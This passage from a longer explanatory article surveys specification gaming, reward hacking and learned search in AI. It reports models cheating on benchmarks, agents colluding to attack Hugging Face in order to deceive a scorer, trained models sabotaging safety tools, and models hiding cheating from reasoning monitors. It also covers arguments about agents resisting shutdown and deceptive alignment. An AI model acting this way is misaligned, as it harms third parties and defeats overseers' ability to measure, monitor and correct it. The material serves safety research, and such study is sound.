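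More reasoning might help a model find shortcuts, but it could also give the model time to reconsider them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings. In one, the file describing a task was empty, and the automatic check covered only the answer's format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the check and then invented a summary of an article it had never seen. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

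All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed the specification more often at high effort, but the effect was small, and for three of them the margins of error overlapped. More reasoning reduced the behaviour in at least one setting for every model, and the two Claude models gamed the specification at least as often without reasoning as with it. Longer reasoning is therefore at most a weak cause in these tests, which do not establish whether it amounts to an internal search.

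### Three time horizons for one model

Exploits also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The tests are more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

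METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same test software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden code describing the expected answer. METR's estimate changed greatly depending on how it treated runs that involved cheating.

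| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

None of the three ways of scoring a run in which the model cheated shows whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success gives the model the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing the work. Excluding such runs removes data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the resulting figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far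 ahead of its competitors.

METR also notes that the test software and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The high rate therefore partly reflects the test conditions, although METR had evaluated other models under similar conditions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit known weaknesses in software. An agent proves success by retrieving a short piece of data called a flag. During these tests, a large group of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

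Staff from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how ExploitGym scored the agents, rather than to steal answers.

The attack is easier to understand as the last in a series of steps. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness the agent had to exploit could not be exploited. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks.

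The agents did not just submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They hoped Hugging Face's systems held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might contain clues. Access to those systems was a means of gaming the score, and the agents gave no weight to the harm to Hugging Face when planning it.

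The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check they feared, so the flags they already had would have been enough. An agent's search depends on what it believes about the evaluator as well as on the evaluator itself, and a false belief led these agents to do more harm than cheating required.

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the shared message board took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents already active there when it began, more than 90% joined quickly. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could give the others information. By dividing the work and sharing results, the group in effect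 searched much more widely than any member could have alone, and reached milestones that METR thinks no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

These conclusions about motives rest mainly on the agents' written reasoning and messages. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, and they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse them. Some records were missing, and about 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had falsified, although all the falsification METR saw was small-scale. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

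### Byrnes's argument about ruthless optimisers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, argues that we should expect such behaviour from AI that chooses its actions through reinforcement learning or through search and planning. These methods find actions that score highly on some function, whether or not a programmer would approve of them. The function has to exist as code, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write one about the real world that would lead to good outcomes if an agent maximised it ruthlessly. Replacing the code with a trained model doesn't solve the problem, because a powerful search would find strange inputs that the model rates highly.

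Avoiding shutdown, copying itself and acquiring resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Byrnes therefore expects a capable planner to take these steps even if no one built in hostility. He also argues that understanding what its designers meant would not make even a highly intelligent agent act on their intentions, because its training rewarded the score.

Programmers have so far dealt with exploits by fixing each one as they found it. According to Byrnes, this works when an agent is confined to a game and the programmers can always respond to what it does. It would fail against an agent that could foresee their corrections and prevent them, by deceiving the programmers if necessary.

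Byrnes accepts the objection that reinforcement learning does not produce perfect maximisers of reward, but thinks it makes little difference. He calls an agent ruthless if it has no concern of its own for people, and an agent can lack that concern while making mistakes or pursuing several goals at once. He does not claim that ruthless AI is certain. In his view, human brains also learn through reinforcement and search, but people usually aren't ruthless, because their innate drives include something that present reward functions lack. He thinks a comparable solution for AI probably exists but that nobody has found it.

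Byrnes largely exempts today's language models from his argument because he thinks their behaviour comes mostly from imitating human writing. He attributes only a small part of it to reinforcement learning, which he says probably pushes them towards ruthlessness. The exemption makes his argument consistent with the fact that chatbots usually behave decently, but it also makes the argument harder to test, because good behaviour can be attributed to imitation and bad behaviour to reinforcement learning.

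### What current models suggest about the argument

The fairest available test compares related models with and without reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models; in each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further. The further-trained model gamed specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training had used mathematics and coding problems, so the larger increase in coding suggests that the behaviour carries over most strongly to tasks like those in training.

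Thaman found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples, exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained through reinforcement learning. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. Greater ability also explains some of the increases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

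The results support Byrnes's view of which way reinforcement learning pushes, but the effect is not automatic. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a deliberate attempt to produce the behaviour, using about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn to cheat unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In separate experiments that trained models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised the cheating to other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

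Commercial models differ even more. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates, measured across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
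| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's own announcement differs slightly, giving a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the best five models and listing GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.2 Astra among them. These differences don't matter because the overall spread is so large.

Developers typically train agents like these with reinforcement learning, so a spread this wide suggests that other training choices matter a great deal. The differences also recur across tests. In the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude models had the lowest rates across all eight settings combined, and an earlier Grok model had the highest. One of the Claude models also had the lowest rate in Thaman's benchmark. The low rates would be difficult to explain if reinforcement learning inevitably produced ruthless behaviour that current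 training could not restrain.

Byrnes could reply that imitation still restrains these models, or that they have learned to avoid cheating where a grader might notice. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, since the agents recognised that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway. But they also risked their own scores to help other agents, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. This is consistent with his definition of ruthlessness, because an agent can help its peers and still not care about the people it harms.

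Low failure rates on a test are also weaker evidence than they appear. With 25 scenarios, one failure would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies that Gray Swan ran the scenarios more than once or gave partial scores. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but gives little evidence about other situations. A model that would cheat in 11% of all situations of a certain kind would still have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of 25 chosen at random.

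Search can also make rare behaviour much more frequent. Suppose that a model cheats in 0.8% of its attempts at a hard task, and that cheating earns a perfect score that honest attempts never reach. Best-of-64, which samples 64 attempts and returns the one with the highest score, would then return a cheating attempt 40% of the time. Rare behaviour can also spread between agents. Among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others.

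A model may also behave better in tests because it recognises them. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take into account its awareness of being evaluated. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which would make their cheating harder to count.

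GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model under its usual setup. About five months later, GPT-6.1 Sol was among the five models with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test, but the tests differ, so comparing the results does not measure an improvement. In June, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR says that determining whether a model behaves better or only hides its faults requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

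## How training produces search that pursues a proxy

A model that exploits its scorer is itself the product of a search. Training is a search over possible versions of a model, which differ in the values of billions of internal numbers called parameters. At each step, the parameters are adjusted in whatever direction raises a score. The finished model may then run its own search over moves, plans or lines of reasoning. Because the training score is a proxy, training can strengthen a habit of taking shortcuts. If the model does search, it may also search for something other than what training rewarded.

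### What rewarding the final answer strengthens

Developers train many reasoning models with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result. Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests on the code, and rewards the attempts that pass.
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that the text of the rewarded attempts becomes more probable and the text of the others less probable.

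If the result passes, the model earns the same reward whether it wrote a sound proof, made a lucky guess or edited the test file.

Suppose a model tries to derive the answer in 80% of its attempts and succeeds in 5% of those. In the other 20%, it guesses an answer and checks it against the question, which works 40% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 4 are correct derivations and 8 are correct guesses, so two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are guesses. If each round of training made the model use each method as often as it appeared among the rewarded attempts, the model would guess 67% of the time after one round and 94% after two. Its accuracy would rise from 12% to 38%, although it would be no better at deriving answers. Real training also shifts the model toward guessing, but in much smaller steps.

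Best-of-N would also favour the guesses, but without changing the model, whereas training makes the preference part of the model. Rewarding each step with a PRM may not help, because a model can learn to exploit the PRM instead.

### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models take such shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They asked three questions about each solution. Did guessing, recall or trial and error replace an essential step? Did the solution bypass the ability the problem was meant to test, rather than use that ability in an unexpected way? And did it establish the answer, or only show that one candidate fitted some of the conditions?

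In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, without knowing how an automatic judge had rated them. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labels to refine the judge, a majority vote of three language models in which no model voted on its own solutions. The judge agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. They then applied it to 3,528 solutions from eleven models. These are the results for five of them:

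| Model | Correct answers | Shortcuts among all solutions | Shortcuts among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. The rate was 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the limit of expert knowledge. Weaker models account for part of the increase, because they attempted only the harder sets. With only the strongest model from each family included, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

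Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judge missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found. But the judge also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. If those error rates held for every model, the judge would overstate any true rate below about 30%. However, when Ren and colleagues used the expert labels to correct an earlier judge's figures for the three strongest models, the estimates rose in every subject. A given model's true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

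Some shortcuts do establish the answer. In the paper's main example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tried nearby primes and found six that worked. A number has only one prime factorisation, so finding these primes proves the answer. The model avoided the number theory that the problem was meant to test, but its answer is as reliable as a derived one, unlike the thallium answer.

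In another experiment, three models received instructions not to use shortcuts and could decline to answer. On hard problems, the strictest instruction cut the shortcut rate from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 were correct answers reached by shortcuts and 3.4 were correct answers reached by sound reasoning. A milder instruction, which allowed trial and error where it was the proper method, reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points and did not reduce the share of sound, correct solutions.

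Ren and colleagues suggest that outcome-based training causes the shortcuts, since guessing and checking sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. They call this a conjecture, and showing causation would require training models with and without such rewards. Some of their results don't fit a simple version of it. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest rate of shortcuts. Between the oldest and newest versions tested, the rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% for GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% for Gemini Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions and then rose to 35.2%. Outcome-based training might still encourage shortcuts, and newer models may need them less often because they can solve more problems properly.

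### Mesa-optimisation

A model can take shortcuts out of habit, without searching. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider what happens if a trained model does search. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Something can produce good results without being an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who invented it did the searching for a good design.

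Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and the score it raises the base objective. If training produces a model that is also an optimiser, they call the model a mesa-optimiser and the objective of its inner search the mesa-objective. Programmers choose only the base objective. Training determines the mesa-objective, settling on one that leads to high-scoring behaviour in the situations covered by training.

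Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things take the same routes and earn the same reward, so training could produce either one. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the second agent still plans an efficient route, but to the chair instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

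This failure can occur even when the reward is correct. The developers wanted the system to reach the door, and the score measured this accurately. Checking the score during training would not reveal the problem, because the two objectives differ only in situations that training did not include.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to its own objective. Such a model could behave well in every test and change its behaviour later.

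### Whether training favours search or habit

Training may never produce an inner search if learned habits do the job. Hubinger and colleagues compare the options with a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible behaviours still under consideration. Suppose training supplies P bits in total, the model will face N kinds of situation, and each kind needs a different behaviour. Building an inner search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits of training. The rest goes into habits and must be divided among the N situations, so each situation receives

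(P − f(x)) / N + x

Without an inner search, each kind of situation would receive P/N. The inner search is therefore worthwhile if N is greater than f(x)/x. For example, a search that contributes 10 bits and takes 1,000 bits to build is worthwhile if there are more than 100 kinds of situation.

The model assumes that nothing learned for one situation helps in another. In practice, one habit can serve many situations, which reduces the advantage of search. Hubinger and colleagues give further reasons why training might favour habits:

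- Developers of most models at the time spent far more computation on training than on each use, so it made sense for training to do most of the work in advance.
- Penalising slow models discourages inner search, which takes time on every use.
- Training improves a model through small changes, and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none, so training may never reach the complete algorithm.

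These arguments are weaker for reasoning models, which can use much more computation on each question and record intermediate results in their reasoning text. Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to store and recall information to make inner search more likely.

Habits can also be unsafe. An agent that had learned to move towards red things without planning would also make the mistake of going to the chair. But it would be more likely to get stuck in an unfamiliar maze, whereas a planning agent could find a new route to the chair.

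### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines MCTS with a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without MCTS. In that setup, the network chooses a move in one pass through its 15 layers, so any look-ahead must happen inside the network. Out of 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead.

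The network has separate internal values, called activations, for each square of the board. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that affected the network's preferred move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced one square's activations with those from the changed position. In the tenth layer, the replacement had an unusually large effect when made at the square where the player's second move would land. It could reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

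Another test set to zero just one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. This number governed the flow from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the change was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. The network was therefore using information about a future move to choose the present one.

Search compares alternatives, so looking ahead along one line of play is not yet search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela's network considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to a different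 set of puzzles and argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found stronger signs of search in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its designers had not given it a planning algorithm. The researchers located plans in the agent's activations, and altering them changed its behaviour. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The learned method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

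### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, but it may choose a later word in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known evidence, an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, it had internal features (patterns of activity that represent a concept) for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line.

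Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model's representation of a planned word must cause the model to write that word later and also influence the words leading up to it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an". The smallest Qwen-3 models they tested always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

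They then changed the features for the planned word. Setting them to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the models had been wrong. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models wrote by default. In rhyming couplets, even the larger models often identified a rhyme early but seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

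A model's activations can also contain information about a future word without that information affecting the output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Replacing those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B's choice of rhyme depended on them. The other models relied throughout on the rhyming word in the first line.

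*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, including some with only a billion parameters. The experiments steered models towards a particular rhyme by altering their activations. This method may explain why the result differs from Ma and Rui's, since steering shows that a model can respond to a planned word but not that it normally plans one.

The experiments on language models examined planning for a word or a line of verse, which is very different from planning to deceive a grader. The chess and Sokoban experiments show that training can produce inner planning, which supports the part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument about learned search. They did not test the other part, that this search may pursue an objective different from the one in training.

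### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Training can also change how a model behaves in situations where it was never rewarded. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave the model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

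Without the hints, the model might have learned to cheat more slowly or not at all. The study shows what can follow once training rewards cheating, but it does not measure how often this happens. According to The Decoder's title, strict instructions not to cheat made the wider misbehaviour more likely. This may be because a model rewarded for cheating after being told not to is also rewarded for disobedience.

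### Penalising the reasoning text

A possible remedy is to read a model's reasoning during training and penalise any plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a test of this on coding tasks. A second language model monitored the reasoning of the model in training, where the model often wrote openly that it intended to cheat. A monitor that could read this reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions.

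When the researchers lowered the reward for attempts that triggered the monitor, the model cheated somewhat less and completed more tasks honestly. But the monitor detected almost none of the cheating that remained. An attempt that cheats without mentioning it passes the tests and avoids the penalty, so outcome-based training strengthens both the cheating and the silence about it. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning text of their most capable models.

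Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case in which OpenAI unintentionally graded some models' reasoning text during training. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added.

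### How readable reasoning remains

Even without such pressure, reasoning text is useful for monitoring only if it shows what the model is doing. A model could write a justification for an answer it had already chosen, or do the important computation in its activations and leave it out of the text.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models could control their written reasoning when instructed to. Thirteen models had to follow instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words in their reasoning. They complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and one open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. A model that cannot keep its reasoning in lowercase would probably struggle to hide a plan in it, but the ability to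 follow formatting instructions is only a rough measure of the ability to evade a monitor.

Later models have weakened this reassurance. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compiles what three developers had disclosed by October 2026. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. It also found that Astra had substantially more control over its reasoning text than GPT-5.6 Sol and could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

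The other developers reported smaller changes. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier Gemini models but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic found that, with the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning text than Claude Mythos Preview. Most of these results come from the developers' own tests, which differ too much to compare companies reliably.

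Media reports have attributed Astra's changes partly to a design that lets it reason more internally before it writes, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. If the reports are right, more of the model's reasoning takes place where a monitor cannot read it, even if the model is not concealing it. Researchers would then have to look for plans in the model's activations, as they have done for chess moves and rhymes.

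## Safety constraints in planners and what they cost

A planner doesn't account for damage that its score leaves out, as when the delivery planner destroyed crops. Designers can add a safety constraint, a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score. A constraint may make the plan longer or harder to find, and it protects only what the planner can detect and predict.

### "Dont-disturb" and "restore"

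Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. One of their examples is a program told to bring disk use below 90%, which succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They proposed two kinds of constraint to prevent such plans:

- Dont-disturb(C) means that no action may make condition C false if it was true at the start. This overrides the user's orders, so the agent must refuse a task that it cannot do safely.
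- Restore(C) allows C to become false during the plan, but the agent must make it true again by the end. Here the user's goal takes priority if the two conflict.

Both constraints refer to the state of the world when the agent received its orders. If a private file is already readable by everyone, the agent doesn't have to hide it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict each other.

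Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses:

1. Disavow: if the harmful effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and can stay.
2. Confront: if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, the planner adds a subgoal of preventing those circumstances.
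3. Evade: the planner adds a step that makes the effect acceptable, such as backing up a file before deleting it.
4. Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, then adds cleanup steps to satisfy the restore constraints. If the agent can easily reverse its actions, the extra planning time grows only in proportion to the number of things to restore. But because the planner ignores restore constraints in the first phase, it may choose an action whose mess cannot be cleaned up, even if a less messy action was available.

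### A vase in the way

Suppose a robot can cross a room in 8 steps by a route that breaks a vase, or in 12 steps by a route that spares it. If designers add a penalty p for breaking the vase, the short route scores 8 + p and the long one 12, and the robot takes the route with the lower score. It therefore breaks the vase if p is below 4 and spares it if p is above 4. A hard constraint, such as dont-disturb(the vase is intact), rules out the short route no matter how many steps it would save, and in this case adds 4 steps to the robot's path.

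A penalty of 5 and a hard constraint lead to the same route here, but not in every room. If the safe route took 20 steps, a robot with a penalty of 5 would break the vase, while one with the hard constraint would walk the 12 extra steps. If there were no safe route, the constrained robot would not cross the room. Designers can avoid deciding how many steps a vase is worth by using a hard constraint, but they must then accept any detour or failure to cross that results.

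A restore constraint would not save the vase. The planner would choose the 8-step route first, find no way to repair the vase, and abandon the cleanup. This constraint suits changes that the robot can undo, such as moving the vase aside.

None of these methods helps if the robot fails to detect the vase. The planner's model then contains no vase, so both routes satisfy the constraint and neither incurs the penalty. The robot takes the 8-step route, and raising the penalty would make no difference. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. They listed weakening these assumptions among the open problems.

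### Constraints can make search cheaper or dearer

If the room is a grid of 100 cells and a constraint forbids 10 of them, only 90 remain to search. Weld and Etzioni note that refusing actions can speed up planning by leaving fewer options at each step. They also warn that a planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and may never stop if none exists. On the grid, forbidden cells across the direct route would make the straight-line heuristic greatly underestimate the remaining distance, so A* might explore many cells it could otherwise have skipped.

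Other constraints enlarge the search. Suppose each cell adds some risk and the total must not exceed 5 units. The robot can reach a doorway in 5 steps with 4 units of risk, or in 7 steps with 1 unit. Going from the doorway to the goal adds 3 more units. Ordinary A* would keep only the 5-step path to the doorway, but its total risk at the goal would be 7 units, over the limit. The planner must also keep the 7-step path, which reaches the goal with 4 units.

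The planner treats each combination of a cell and a risk level as a separate state. With 6 possible risk levels, from 0 to 5, the 100 cells become up to 600 states. A second limit with 6 levels, such as one on noise, would raise the maximum to 3,600 states.

### Limits on average cost

When actions have uncertain results, planners often use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has states and actions as before, but each action leads to its possible next states with given probabilities. Each step earns a reward and incurs a separate cost, which measures harm. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to

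maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ Δ

where Δ is the cost budget. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, call this the leading framework for safe decisions under uncertainty. Designers have to choose a budget instead of deciding how much reward each unit of harm is worth.

The Lagrangian method finds the corresponding penalty automatically. It puts a price λ on each unit of cost and solves an ordinary planning problem in which the planner maximises reward − λ × cost. If the resulting policy exceeds the budget, the method raises λ, and if the policy stays below the budget, it lowers λ:

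new λ = old λ + step size × (expected cost − Δ)

with λ never falling below zero.

Suppose breaking the vase has a cost of 1 and Δ is 0.25, so the robot is allowed to break the vase in up to a quarter of its crossings. At λ = 3 it always takes the short route, which exceeds the budget, so λ rises. At λ = 5 it always takes the long route, so λ falls. At λ = 4 the two routes are equally good, and the best policy within the budget takes the short one 25% of the time. The crossing then takes 11 steps on average, whereas a robot that must always choose the same route needs 12.

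Randomising can make better use of a budget, but people may not want it. McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. According to *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022), doctors may also prefer a fixed policy to a better random one. In that paper's tests, however, some policies performed substantially worse when they could not randomise.

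### Why an average permits rare disasters

Under a limit on average harm, a small, certain harm counts the same as a huge, unlikely one with the same average. For example, a plan that causes 1 unit of harm on every run has the same average as a plan that causes 1,000 units in one run out of 1,000 and none in the rest.

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure. In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) define a set of failures, such as two aircraft coming too close, and require the probability that any of them happens during a run to be at most Δ. They note that industries such as aviation already state their safety requirements in this form. The strictest constraints allow no violation in any possible run.

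The table applies three limits to four plans: an average cost of at most 1, at most a 1% chance that the cost exceeds 10, and a cost that never exceeds 10.

| Plan | Average of at most 1 | At most a 1% chance of exceeding 10 | Never exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always costs 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Costs 1,000 in 0.1% of runs, otherwise 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Costs 20 in 4% of runs, otherwise 0 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
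| Always costs 5 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The chance constraint still permits the disaster that costs 1,000, because it limits how often the cost exceeds 10, not by how much. Designers who care about the worst outcomes would need a separate, stricter limit on their probability. The constraint also applies to each run separately, so a 1% chance of failure per run becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent runs.

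### How hard constrained planning is

The constrained shortest path problem is to find the fastest route whose total risk stays within a limit. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If a route passes through 30 rooms, and the robot can cross each one either quickly or more slowly with less risk, there are more than a billion combinations. The best choice in one room depends on how much risk the robot takes in the others.

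*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies problems in which the accumulated cost must stay within a limit at every moment. Such a problem is hard even with a single state, two actions, and costs and rewards that are known whole numbers. With two or more such limits, just finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

The grid with 600 states was manageable because it had only 6 risk levels. With a million levels, the same grid could have 100 million states. Rounding risk to fewer levels makes the search faster but less exact, and the plan might exceed the true limit unless the planner rounds up.

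With uncertain outcomes, the difficulty depends on the constraint and on whether the policy may randomise:

- Average cost with randomising: linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies.
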